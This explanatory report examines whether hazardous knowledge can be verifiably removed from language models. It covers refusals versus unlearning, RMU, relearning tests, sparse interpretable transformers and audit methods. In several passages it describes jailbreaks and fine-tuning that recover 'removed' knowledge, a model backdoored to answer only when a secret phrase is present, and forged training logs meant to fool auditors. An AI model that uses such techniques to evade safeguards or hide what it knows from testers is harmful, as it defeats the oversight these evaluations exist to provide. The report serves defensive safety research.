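# Sparse and Interpretable Models as a Route to Verifiable Knowledge Removal in Large Language Models

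## What does it mean to remove knowledge from a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict what comes next in text by training on a very large body of it. It also learns facts and skills from almost every subject the text covers, including some its developer would rather it lacked, such as how to grow a dangerous virus or turn a software flaw into a working attack. Knowledge removal is the attempt to delete a chosen body of knowledge from the model and leave the rest intact. Verifiable removal also requires enough evidence to convince an outsider that the knowledge is gone. One line of research pursues verifiable removal through the design of the network itself. If a model consisted of a small number of separate, readable parts, people could find the parts that hold the dangerous knowledge, cut them out and check the result.

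### Safeguards that leave the knowledge in place

Developers today mostly leave dangerous knowledge in the model and limit its use. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests, screen its inputs and outputs with classifiers (smaller models that flag forbidden topics), and restrict access to the least guarded version. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as configurations of one model "sharing identical model weights" (the learned numbers that determine what a network computes). Fable 5.1 is open to the public, and its safeguards pass requests for penetration testing, exploit generation and life-science research to the company's Opus models, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of these limits for vetted people and organisations. In Semafor's *Anthropic releases guardrailed version of Mythos for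 public use*, a company spokesperson said the difference between the previous pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, was "not what the model can do, but what our safeguards will allow".

OpenAI has measured the effect of the same arrangement. Its biology model GPT-Rosalind-6, which only approved organisations may use, has the same weights as its general model GPT-6 Astra and received no further training, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). On a test of biological-risk knowledge, Rosalind refused 9.4% of the questions and Astra refused 29.2%. With refusals counted as failures, Rosalind scored 78.3% and Astra scored 63.3%. Because the models share the same weights, they have learned the same things, so the 15-point difference comes from the limits on answering. OpenAI also computes a score that counts every refusal as correct, to estimate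 the capability that safety training may hide. Rosalind scores 85.0% on this measure.

The developer can move the refusal boundary. OpenAI trained Astra so that the company can make the boundary stricter for users it flags as high-risk. The boundary also needs maintenance. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes OpenAI's disclosure that it adjusted the boundaries of two later models after they became less resistant to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals).

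These safeguards work best while the developer controls access to the model. Rathi and Radford (2026) point out in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that developers who offer a model only through their own interface can block dangerous exchanges with classifiers, though jailbreaks that take little effort get past even those. Developers lose this control when they release the weights. Users can then decide whether to run a classifier and can train the refusals out of the model, and nobody can recall the weights. Open-weight developers therefore have the most to gain from real removal, since a model without the dangerous knowledge would not need safeguards to keep users from getting it.

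### Removal and suppression

Knowledge, capability and behaviour are easy to confuse. Knowledge, in the narrow sense, is a stock of facts, such as which strain or temperature to use, or which library function has the flaw. Capability is the power to carry out a task, such as planning an experiment or writing an exploit. It depends on those facts and on general skills, like reasoning and programming, that every developer wants to keep. Behaviour is how the model responds to a given prompt. Astra and Rosalind have the same knowledge but behave differently. A model that has lost a set of facts may still do the task if the user pastes them into the prompt, so removal limits capability only where the missing facts were the obstacle.

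Removing knowledge from a language model means changing the model so that it no longer holds the knowledge, and restoring it takes about as much training as teaching it afresh. Suppression only stops the model from showing knowledge it still holds. Refusals are a form of suppression. A change deep inside the network that turns every answer on virology into nonsense is also suppression if a little further training brings the right answers back. Because both removal and suppression can produce wrong answers, researchers also run relearning tests, in which they retrain the model and measure how quickly the knowledge returns.

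The research field that tries to bring about either result in a finished model goes by the name of unlearning. Its practitioners divide text into forget data, which carries the unwanted knowledge, and retain data, which carries what the model must keep. The traditional aim, as *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) gives it, is a model that behaves indistinguishably from one retrained without the forget data. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) distinguishes two grades of this. Exact unlearning requires the edited model U and the retrained model R to follow the same probability distribution (a distribution, because training involves chance). Approximate unlearning tolerates a bounded gap. In the usual form, for any set S of possible models,

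Pr[U ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[R ∈ S] + δ,

and the same holds with U and R exchanged. When ε and δ are both zero, the approximate guarantee becomes the exact one. A technique called SISA reaches the exact standard by splitting the training data into portions and saving intermediate copies of the model, so that a deletion request means retraining only on the portion concerned, but the overhead is prohibitive for large language models.

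Much of the research published as unlearning does not try to match a model retrained without the forget data. *Position* (2026), a paper on the overuse of the term, lists methods that instead lower the probability of certain outputs, scramble internal states, overwrite one answer with another, teach refusal, or leave the model unchanged and intervene around it at run time. The paper also points out that even a retrained model may produce similar outputs if the information survives elsewhere in the training text. Deleting documents therefore may not delete the knowledge in them. A privacy request may concern only one passage. Removing everything about a single entity is much harder, according to the *Survey*, because its facts are tied up with facts about other entities, and a field such as virology is larger still.

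### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running record at each position in the text that passes through the network's layers. Each layer takes the record as input and adds its output to it.

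A layer has two main components. Attention carries information between positions, so the vector at one word can include information from an earlier word. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream, applies a simple function that typically mutes low values, and adds its output back to the stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

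Weights are the fixed multipliers in these sums. Activations are the values of those sums for a particular input, and they change with every token. Knowledge is stored in the weights and becomes visible in the activations, so blocking an activation while the model runs does not remove the knowledge. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training a finished model further, usually on a small body of text.

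OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes a computation small enough to trace in full. A model trained on Python code must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One channel of the residual stream (one number in the vector) marks single quotes and another marks double quotes. Two MLP neurons in the lowest layer turn these into two signals, one for the presence of a quotation mark and one for its type. Attention in layer 10 finds the opening mark and copies its type to the last position, where the model predicts the matching mark. The OpenAI team calls such a set of parts a circuit, and it had to train an unusual kind of model to find one this clean.

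### The standard example of unlearning

Researchers usually have to edit ordinary models, in which nobody can trace virology the way OpenAI traced quotation marks. RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, gets around this by never asking where the knowledge is. It acts on hidden states, the activations in the residual stream partway up the network. Let h(x) be the hidden state that the edited model computes on a text x, and h₀(x) the one that the original model computes. The researcher picks a random direction u once, together with a scale c, and fine-tunes a few layers to make the following sum small, where f is forget data and r is retain data:

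‖h(f) − c·u‖² + α‖h(r) − h₀(r)‖²

The sum shrinks as the hidden state for a page of virology moves towards the random direction, where it is of little use to the later layers, and as the hidden state for any other page stays where it used to be. The number α sets the weight of the second term.

Nathaniel Li and colleagues introduced RMU in 2024 alongside the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. WMDP has become the usual test for unlearning methods. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. An unlearning method does well if it lowers the model's WMDP score to about 25% while keeping its scores on general tests about the same.

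The RMU objective rewards a scrambled hidden state, though, and does not require erasure. RMU edits only a few layers, and the others keep whatever they stored. In the terms of *Position*, this looks more like obfuscation than unlearning. *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) similarly reports that existing methods can suppress harmful knowledge but leave a substantial amount of it in the parameters, which it attributes to "cover layers" that mask what remains. Rathi and Radford, citing earlier studies, write that current unlearning fails against just a few steps of adversarial fine-tuning. One reason they give is that models are not organised in a way that lends itself to surgical extraction.

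### Superposition

Part of that disorganisation has a geometric explanation. OpenAI observes that most neurons in an ordinary network seem to perform many distinct functions. The usual account is superposition, in which the network stores more concepts than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions. This works because most texts involve only a few concepts at a time, so the concepts rarely interfere with each other.

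Take a network with just two neurons and three concepts to store, say virology, baking and chess. It can place them 120 degrees apart, like the spokes of a three-spoked wheel:

- virology = (1, 0)
- baking = (−0.5, 0.87)
- chess = (−0.5, −0.87)

The network detects whether a text is about baking by measuring how far its current state points along the baking direction and setting any negative value to zero. A text about baking gives 1 for baking and −0.5, which becomes zero, for each of the other two concepts, so two neurons can store three concepts without confusion.

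Now suppose a developer deletes virology by removing everything that points along its direction, which here means setting the first number to zero. This removes virology, but it also changes baking to (0, 0.87) and chess to (0, −0.87). Each is now about 0.87 of its former length, and the two are exact opposites. Before the edit, a text about a baker who plays chess put the network in the state (−1, 0), which registers at half strength on both subjects. After the edit, the two contributions cancel, so that text produces the same state as one about neither subject. Switching off the second neuron instead would be worse, because it would leave virology intact and turn both baking and chess into (−0.5, 0), making them impossible to tell apart.

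This problem disappears with three neurons, one for each concept. Virology is (1, 0, 0), baking is (0, 1, 0) and chess is (0, 0, 1). Setting the first number to zero deletes virology and leaves baking and chess at full length and at right angles to each other.

Real models have thousands of dimensions, so any two concepts can overlap much less. Deleting one direction leaves a neighbour at angle θ with sin θ of its length, or 99.6% at 85 degrees. But a field of knowledge occupies many directions, and the small losses from deleting each one add up.

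### Three kinds of sparsity

If crowding is the problem, the obvious remedy is a network in which fewer parts are active at once or fewer parts are connected. Researchers call such networks sparse, meaning that most of something is zero, but the word covers three separate properties. An MLP layer in which 1,000 neurons each take 1,000 inputs, for a million weights in all, can illustrate the differences.

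Weight sparsity means that most of the connections are exactly zero. If each of the 1,000 neurons keeps only 20 of its inputs, 20,000 weights remain, and a person can list all of a neuron's inputs. All 1,000 neurons may still be active on every token. OpenAI's model for the quotation marks is weight-sparse. The team took a design close to GPT-2 and forced the vast majority of its weights to zero, which left each neuron with a few dozen connections at most.

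Activation sparsity means that only a few units are active on any one input. A model may use all of its million weights, but perhaps 20 neurons are active on one token and a different 20 on the next. Researchers can also get sparse activations from an ordinary model after training by adding a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the model's dense activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary.

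Expert sparsity means that only a few of many sub-networks run on each token. A mixture-of-experts model might split a layer into 50 blocks of 20 neurons and use a small router to select two blocks for each token. Inside a selected block, every connection may be non-zero and every neuron may be active. Developers adopted the design to save computation, and it doesn't require the blocks to match subjects that a person would recognise.

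A network can have any one of these properties without the others. For removing knowledge, weight sparsity could help by making connections traceable, activation sparsity by leaving a short list of features to inspect on each input, and expert sparsity by providing a block that can be removed whole. None of them guarantees that each part of the network handles only one subject, since a neuron with 20 connections can still help process text about both virology and baking.

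### Locate, delete, verify

The proposal to remove knowledge through sparse, interpretable models has three steps, and each depends on an assumption that could fail independently.

Researchers **locate** the parts of the model that carry the dangerous knowledge, for instance by running forget data through it and tracing which parts respond. This assumes that the knowledge sits in identifiable parts and that the search finds all of them. OpenAI's circuits pass a strict test on their own tasks. A circuit still works after the rest of the model is removed, and deleting the circuit's few connections makes the model fail. This test links the circuit to only one behaviour on one set of prompts. The model might produce the same fact by another path when somebody asks for it in Finnish or as part of a longer problem.

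To delete knowledge, researchers set the parts of the network that hold it to zero, assuming that those parts do little else. Superposition breaks this assumption in ordinary models. When a network is short of room, unrelated topics such as baking, chess and virology share neurons. Sparsity is meant to restore the assumption, and adding neurons can remove this accidental overlap. Neither can separate virology from vaccine research where the two depend on the same facts, so someone has to decide what to give up.

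Verifying removal means showing that the knowledge is gone. With an ordinary model, the evidence is that attempts to recover the knowledge have failed, but a better attempt might succeed. With a readable model, an inspector might also be able to examine the remaining parts and find nothing that stores the knowledge or could readily rebuild it. This requires the description of each part to be faithful, meaning that it matches what the full model computes, and the descriptions together to cover the whole network. OpenAI acknowledges that large parts of the computation in its sparse models remain uninterpreted, and those models are far smaller than the ones people now worry about. Until that changes, an inspector cannot certify that knowledge is absent just by reading the model, and evidence of removal still depends on attempts to recover the knowledge.

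## What would show that knowledge has been removed?

To show that knowledge has been removed, researchers need evidence that suppression could not also produce. From weakest to strongest, the available kinds of evidence are question-and-answer tests, tests under varied prompting, relearning tests, equivalence with a filtered model (one trained without the data to be forgotten), an explanation of how the network works in which no remaining part carries the knowledge, and a mathematical guarantee.

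### Asking the model

A question-and-answer test such as WMDP measures whether a model gives the right answer when asked directly. A model that never learned virology scores about 25%, the rate expected by chance, but so does a model whose hidden states RMU has scrambled. A score well below 25% is a warning sign, because a model can avoid the right answer more often than chance only if some part of it still identifies that answer.

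Testers can look for knowledge that plain questions miss by rephrasing the questions, translating them, spreading a request over several turns or trying jailbreaks. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, cite cases where this worked. After one attempt to make a model forget the Harry Potter books, other researchers recovered information just by changing the format of the questions. The unlearning method RMU resisted many automated jailbreaks but failed against some that people wrote by hand. A prompt that recovers the knowledge shows that it is still there, but failing to find such a prompt doesn't show that the knowledge is gone, because nobody can try every prompt. A developer could train a model to answer only when the prompt contains a secret phrase, and the model would pass every test that left the phrase out.

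Testers who can look inside the model can also use a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the answer from the model's activations. A probe has access only to the activations on a given prompt, and it too can miss knowledge. Deeb and Roger point out that probes do poorly on models edited with RMU, although jailbreaks still get answers out of the same models.

### Retraining on some facts and testing others

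Relearning tests go further because they change the weights. The simplest version fine-tunes the edited model on forget data. If the model then gives an answer it was trained on, the tester can't tell whether the training uncovered old knowledge or supplied new knowledge.

Deeb and Roger designed a test that distinguishes removing knowledge from suppressing it. They randomly split a set of facts the model knows into two groups, T and V. They apply an unlearning method to both groups, retrain the model on T alone and then test it on V. If the facts are independent, learning T doesn't help the model guess V, so any V facts it recovers must still have been in the weights after unlearning. The model can recover them because the unlearning method suppressed both groups in the same way, and retraining on T tends to undo the suppression for V as well.

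Behind the test is an exact definition of removal. Take a question whose answer nobody could work out from general knowledge, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the correct answer, θ the weights after the original training and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The method has removed the fact completely if and only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. At zero, someone with the weights and unlimited skill could do no better than guess. Nobody can calculate this number for a real language model, so accuracy on V after retraining stands in for it. High accuracy means that the information is there. Low accuracy suggests that it is gone but does not prove it.

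Deeb and Roger ran their main experiments on Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model with eight billion parameters. They used three unlearning methods: RMU; gradient difference, which makes the forget text less probable while training normally on retain text; and training the model on wrong answers. They tested the methods on dates of twentieth-century events, questions from the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, a cleaned-up version of WMDP, and invented birthdays. For each dataset, T held 628 facts and V held 157. They used plain prose for the unlearning and multiple-choice questions for the quiz, because a method that removes a fact should remove it in every format.

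They then calculated a recovery rate, which is the edited model's accuracy on V after retraining divided by the original model's accuracy on V after the same retraining. Retraining the original model too controls for any benefit from practising the format. For all three sets of facts that the model had learned in its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method, at settings that reduced accuracy on retain data by no more than 5%. Retraining still recovered most of the forgotten dates when Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU until accuracy on retain data fell to 25%.

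The recovery rate somewhat overstates how much knowledge returned, because it counts correct guesses. If the original model scores 60% and the edited one 53%, the rate is 88%, but the edited model has regained 80% of the original's margin over the 25% expected from guessing. Even after correcting for guessing, most of the knowledge had survived.

### Why the facts must be independent

The test requires that T reveal nothing about V, and ordinary benchmarks do not meet that condition. WMDP contains near-duplicates, including two versions of a question about the same file in a 2014 Jeep Cherokee. If one version were in T and the other in V, retraining would teach the model the answer, and the tester would mistake this for recovery. WMDP also has groups of questions that test a single skill, so training on some would improve performance on the rest. Deeb and Roger filtered out both kinds, leaving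 785 of the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions.

The invented birthdays are independent because each pairs a random name with a random year. As a check, Deeb and Roger retrained a model that had never learned any of the birthdays on T, and it scored at most 31.2% on V, not far above guessing. In the test itself, RMU still had a high recovery rate, but unlike on the other three sets, gradient difference and training on wrong answers had rates below 35%, little more than guessing would produce. An earlier version of the experiment had recovered the birthdays, but its dataset accidentally gave some names two different birthdays, and the result changed after the correction.

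The model had learned the birthdays in a short round of fine-tuning and the other facts during its original training. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. If so, researchers who teach a model invented facts and then remove them will overestimate how well their method works on knowledge from original training, such as virology. This evidence comes from a single dataset, whose facts were unusual in being random as well as recently learned.

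Because the test requires independence, it also cannot cover a capability such as programming, which does not divide into pieces that reveal nothing about one another. There is therefore no suitable T and V. The test can measure whether a model has lost a list of facts about viruses, but not whether it has lost the ability to plan an experiment.

### Unlearning that is harder to reverse

Researchers have since used the same test to develop more robust unlearning methods. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined which directions in a model's activations change during unlearning and which change back during retraining. They ranked the directions by how much the activations vary along them on forget data. A few dominant directions account for most of the variation, and many minor ones account for the rest. Standard unlearning mostly changed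 the dominant directions, and retraining often reversed more than 90% of that change. Changes to the minor directions were more likely to last.

Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant components from the activations before computing the unlearning objective, so that the objective acts on the minor ones. It worked best in combination with two earlier techniques. MLP Breaking pushes the outputs of the MLP layers away from their original directions on forget data. CIR, a 2025 method by Sondej and Yang, removes the dominant components from each weight update. The table gives the percentage accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on V before and after retraining on T.

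| Facts | Original model | RMU | MLP Breaking + CIR | MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP cybersecurity | 57.6 | 28.7 → 54.6 | 20.2 → 37.2 | 25.9 → 31.6 |
| WMDP biology | 64.0 | 26.7 → 49.8 | 22.1 → 29.7 | 22.8 → 26.4 |
| Dates of events | 68.4 | 33.0 → 64.3 | 32.7 → 39.4 | 25.9 → 30.9 |

On cybersecurity, retraining restored about 91% of the original model's margin over guessing in the RMU model, compared with about 20% in the model that combined all three techniques. The combination also did little damage elsewhere, lowering the MMLU score from 65.1% to 64.7%, while RMU lowered it to 52.8%.

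This is a large improvement on the 2024 results, but it may not be removal. Deeb and Roger warn that their test could miss knowledge if a method hid each fact in a separate part of the network, because undoing the suppression of T would then not restore V. Xiao and colleagues describe the minor components as storing information specific to individual samples. A method that concentrates on these components might erase the facts or hide them one at a time, and either would produce a low score on V. They also tested mainly against relearning, and left jailbreaks and the recovery of knowledge by compressing the weights for future work.

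### Relearning evidence depends on a budget

Any capable model can learn virology given enough text and computing power. A relearning test with no limit on either would therefore always teach the model virology, even if the model had known none at the start. Testers have to set limits, so a negative result holds only for the data, compute and training settings they tried.

If independent facts come back, they were still in the weights, however much effort it took to recover them. Failing to recover them is weaker evidence, because a larger effort might still succeed. Deeb and Roger saw this with RepNoise, a method designed to make harmful fine-tuning difficult. After they tried a wider range of training settings, the protected model did as well as the original.

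Xiao and colleagues' theory shows how much the budget can matter. In a simplified model of training, the share of the change along component k that retraining reverses is about

1 − exp(−c·σₖ²·T),

where σₖ² is the variance along that component, T is now the number of retraining steps, and c is a constant. Suppose a dominant component has 100 times the variance of a minor one. By the time retraining has reversed 99% of the change along the dominant component, it has reversed only 4.5% along the minor one. A tester who stopped there would conclude that the minor change was permanent, but on this formula 100 times as many steps would reverse 99% of that too. Xiao and colleagues give a further argument that the training signal along minor components averages out, so that even unlimited retraining would not reliably rebuild them. That argument relies on the same simplified model and on the attacker's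 data resembling the forget data in its main patterns.

The choice of fine-tuning data matters as well. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Fan and colleagues that fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated tasks can also undo unlearning. A user could accidentally restore some of the removed virology knowledge without using any virology texts.

### Comparison with a filtered model

When a test trains on the forget data itself, the number of steps means little without a baseline. Suppose an edited model recovers its virology score after 500 steps. Deeb and Roger point out that this number alone doesn't show whether the knowledge was hidden or absent. A filtered model, trained without virology data, provides a baseline. If it needs 50,000 steps to reach the same score, most of the knowledge was still in the edited model. If it also needs about 500, the edited model had no more knowledge left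 to recover than the filtered one. Researchers can report the result as the ratio of the compute the two models need.

Equivalence with a filtered model is stronger evidence than a failed attack, because the filtered model shows how a model without the knowledge should perform. But it covers only the tests that someone has run. The filter may also have missed some virology, in which case the two models would match because both contain that knowledge. Because training involves chance, two filtered models will differ, so a careful comparison needs several of them, and training even one large model is very expensive.

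Exact unlearning, the formal version of this standard, is even harder to check because it compares probability distributions, and an auditor usually has one edited model and no retrained ones. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) calls definitions of this type "generally not auditable". The paper replaces the comparison with a statistical independence condition that an auditor can test on the model's outputs.

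### Certified unlearning

A developer might avoid the comparison by proving in advance that an unlearning method works. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) defines an unlearning algorithm as a procedure that updates the model, paired with a certificate that guarantees the result. Retraining from scratch is the simplest example, since its certificate is the fact that the new model never used the data. For faster procedures, the certificate is typically a proof that bounds the gap approximate unlearning allows. According to the paper, test results are a helpful addition to a certificate but not enough alone, given how sensitive the data can be.

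Proving such a bound requires knowing how far a few documents can move the final weights. This is manageable if the training objective has a single lowest point, because training on slightly different data then ends up nearby. Neural networks have objectives with many low points. Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) note in *The Measure of Deception* that even a minor change in the data can send training to a different low point and produce a qualitatively different model. They add that the effect is greater when the deleted data forms a distinct cluster, as virology documents would.

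Even a perfect certificate would cover only the listed documents, and the same knowledge may survive in others.

### What an outsider can check

An outsider who can only send prompts can gather only the two weakest kinds of evidence. An outsider who has the weights can also run relearning tests. A developer who wants to prove more might offer the weights with a record of how they were produced, but such a record is hard to rely on.

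*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) showed that different training data can lead to the same weights. Each training step moves the weights by an average over a batch of examples, and two different batches can have almost the same average. An auditor therefore can't prove from the final weights that a given document was left out. A training log, which lists the batches and includes copies of the model saved during training, lets the auditor repeat the steps, but it isn't proof either. A dishonest developer could keep the original model and submit a forged log in which other examples replace the forbidden ones. Different hardware gives slightly different results, so the auditor has to tolerate small discrepancies, and the forgery could fall within that tolerance. Thudi and colleagues demonstrated close matches on LeNet-5,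 a small network that recognises handwritten digits.

Later work suggests that forgery is harder than this implies. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured the discrepancies that hardware causes in several types of network, including transformers. Existing forgeries left errors that were often several orders of magnitude larger, so an informed auditor would catch them. Dixit and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, the data usable in a forgery makes up a vanishingly small part of all possible data. A forger would need very unusual examples, which an auditor could look for with statistical tests. Neither result rules out a better forgery, but both make a log stronger evidence than Thudi and colleagues feared, provided the developer is willing to hand over the log and the data.

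Thudi and colleagues concluded that an auditor has to verify the process that produced the weights. This applies to certified methods too, since a certificate is worthless if the developer ran a different procedure. They proposed verifiable computation, which uses cryptography to prove that a computer carried out a stated calculation. *zkUnlearner* (2025) applies the idea to unlearning with zero-knowledge proofs, which can establish that a statement is true without disclosing the private information behind it, and adds defences against two published forging attacks. Thudi and colleagues point out that a developer could still give a valid proof of a calculation that used forged examples, so an auditor would also need controls on the source of the data. They expected such checks to require more resources than ordinary users have and suggested leaving them to a trusted regulator.

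All of this concerns which documents the model was trained on. That is the right question for someone who wants their personal data deleted, but it matters less for dangerous knowledge. A regulator worried about virology wants to know what a user could extract from the weights, however they were produced. Two identical sets of weights are equally dangerous even if one developer can show a clean training log. The impossibility result therefore leaves open whether an outsider could examine the weights and find that the knowledge is missing.

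### What a readable model could add

Such an examination might find knowledge that unlearning left in place, as in a model that Deeb and Roger built. They taught it the invented birthdays while keeping the upper half of its layers fixed, until it got 98% right. Then they fixed the lower half and applied unlearning only to the upper half. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell to 35%, although the layers that stored them had not changed. Retraining on some of the birthdays quickly brought accuracy on the others back to 83%.

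In that case the behavioural test worked indirectly, by retraining the model and seeing which facts came back. Someone who could read the model's layers would have found the birthdays in the lower layers, and seen that later layers blocked them, without any retraining. Reading could also reveal facts that a method had hidden one at a time or behind a secret phrase, which prompts and relearning tests are most likely to miss. A behavioural test can only sample what a model does, whereas an account of the mechanism also covers inputs that nobody has tried. But the account has to be faithful to the whole network, and outsiders need a way to check it without trusting its author.

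In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found a way to do this for very small models. They trained 151 transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one layer, no MLP and 8,320 parameters, going by the dimensions they report. They found that the models give a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the one just below it, then copy the number with the most attention. They used this explanation to prove a lower bound on a model's accuracy.

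Without an explanation of how the model works, the only way to prove its accuracy is to run it on all 16.8 million possible inputs. That takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations and gives the exact accuracy, 99.92% on average. A proof that used part of the explanation took about 2²⁵ operations, roughly four million times fewer, and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95.3%. Proofs that used the whole explanation took about 2²¹ operations, but the best of these guaranteed only about 70%, because the explanation left out small details of what the models do.

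These proofs assume the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out. A bad explanation therefore weakens the guarantee without making it false, and an outsider can run the calculation on the weights without trusting whoever wrote the explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a general way to grade mechanistic explanations, since accurate explanations give tighter bounds and simple ones give shorter proofs.

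The same caution makes the method hard to scale. When Gross and colleagues simplified several of a model's matrices at once, each simplification introduced a small error, and they had to assume in the proof that these errors combined in the worst possible way. This made the guarantee worthless even though the real error was tiny. They call this the key challenge for the approach, and errors can build up in many more places in a deep network.

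Gross and colleagues proved that models succeed at a task, but verifying removal would require proving that a model fails. Their framework allows any measure of performance, so in principle someone could try to prove that a model gets virology questions wrong even when every unexplained part is set to whatever value would help it most. This would require a formal definition of a virology question, which is much harder to write than a definition of the largest of four numbers. The method would also have to be extended to MLP layers, where researchers think much factual knowledge is stored. Even then, a proof about fixed weights would not distinguish removal from suppression, because a model that reliably refuses virology questions also fails to answer them. A proof of removal would have to cover every model that an attacker could reach by fine-tuning within a stated budget, or show that no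 part of the network carries the knowledge.

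## How does training with mostly zero weights make circuits readable?

We must be able to read a network before we can prove that it lacks a body of knowledge. Gross and colleagues did this reading for transformers that had one layer and performed one task. OpenAI tried to make larger models with more varied abilities readable by forcing most of their weights to be zero during training. The quotation-mark example comes from these weight-sparse models. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) gives the full method and results.

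### Training on a budget of connections

Most of Gao and colleagues' GPT-2-style models have eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 channels, and process up to 256 tokens at a time. The training text was Python code written by larger OpenAI models, with 10 billion tokens of especially simple, repetitive code and 25 billion tokens closer to ordinary Python.

Training a network consists of many small steps. At each step a standard algorithm called AdamW works out how to change every weight so that the model predicts the next token slightly better. Gao and colleagues added one operation at the end of the step. In each weight matrix W they kept the k entries furthest from zero and set all the others to exactly zero:

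W ← top_k(W + ΔW),

where ΔW is the change that AdamW proposes. If a matrix held only the four weights 0.90, −0.02, 0.40 and 0.05, and k were 2, the result would be 0.90, 0, 0.40 and 0. A zero need not be permanent. AdamW still proposes changes to the zeroed weights, and one of them returns if its new value is larger than that of a current survivor.

The model starts out dense, meaning that any weight can be nonzero. The number of weights allowed to be nonzero, k, then falls steadily to its final value over the first half of training, because reducing it gradually made the models considerably easier to train. For the largest and sparsest models, the reduction took 80% of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero at the end. The limit on weights covers the token embeddings (the vectors that tokens start with) as well as the attention and MLP layers. Gao and colleagues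 also imposed some activation sparsity, keeping only the largest quarter of the activations at each point where a layer reads, computes or writes. A stricter limit on activations made the models worse without making them more readable.

The model has one deliberately dense part, a table with a row and a column for each of the 2,048 tokens in the vocabulary. The table adjusts the model's prediction based only on the most recent token. Without it, the model would have to use scarce connections to memorise which token usually follows which. The table has four million entries, but it is easy to interpret because each entry concerns a single pair of tokens.

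Ordinary networks are hard to edit because concepts share neurons, and the limit on nonzero weights discourages this sharing. In the earlier example of virology, baking and chess sharing two neurons, the direction for baking was (−0.5, 0.87), so any later neuron that responds to baking needs a connection to both. If baking has its own neuron, one connection is enough. An ordinary model can have the extra connection without losing another, but a sparse model has to drop one elsewhere. Training therefore favours representing each concept in as few neurons as possible, provided there are enough neurons for all the concepts. Gao and colleagues could add neurons by widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same.

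In experiments, setting more weights to zero in a model of fixed size made its circuits smaller and its predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant made the circuits smaller and the predictions better. Longer training improved the predictions but generally made the circuits larger. The circuits have so far stayed readable only in models with up to some tens of millions of nonzero weights, and training these models takes far more compute than training ordinary ones.

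### Cutting a circuit out of the model

To test whether the models had become easier to untangle, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens in a piece of Python. One is the quotation-mark task. In another, the right token depends on whether the code earlier defined a variable as a set or a string. Other tasks involve telling a `for` loop from a `while` loop and copying a variable's name.

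They then searched for the smallest circuit, or part of the model, that could do each task, and measured it in the smallest units available, nodes and edges. A node is one neuron, one attention channel, or one point where a layer reads from or writes to a single channel of the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. A neuron that reads from one channel and writes to one channel forms a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

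Every node gets a switch, which has the same setting for all prompts and all positions in the text. When the switch is off, the node's activation stays frozen at its average over the training data. This is mean ablation, and it means that the node can no longer tell the rest of the network anything about the prompt at hand. The search adjusts the switches to minimise

task loss + λ · (number of nodes left on),

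where λ sets how much a smaller circuit is worth. An on-off switch gives a training algorithm no slope to follow, since a slight nudge usually changes nothing. Gao and colleagues got around this by keeping the hard switch when the model runs and substituting the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve when they calculate how to adjust it.

The search stops at a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% on the right answer. An even split between the two answers would give a loss of 0.69. Gao and colleagues made 256 pruning runs for each combination of model and task to tune the search settings. They also rescaled the pruned model's final outputs to correct its confidence, though they say it is unclear whether that adjustment is justified in general.

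### How much smaller the circuits are

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model and a dense model that predicted their training text about equally well. Averaged over the tasks, the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than the dense model's. The ratio was about the same at every target loss they chose, and they could make a circuit as accurate as they liked by adding edges.

Some of this gap may come from how circuit size is measured. The main measure is the number of edges, and in a dense model nearly every pair of nodes that could have an edge does, so a sparse circuit would have fewer edges than a dense one with the same number of nodes. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the comparison by counting nodes. He trained sparse and dense models on SimpleStories, a collection of short stories in English, and tested them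 on three language tasks. The sparse models had smaller circuits on two tasks that involved choosing a pronoun to match a name. On the third, deciding whether a sentence should end in a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one, and the difference was smaller. The effect therefore also appears with a different measure and a different kind of text, though Drori also argues that the search can produce circuits that misdescribe the full model.

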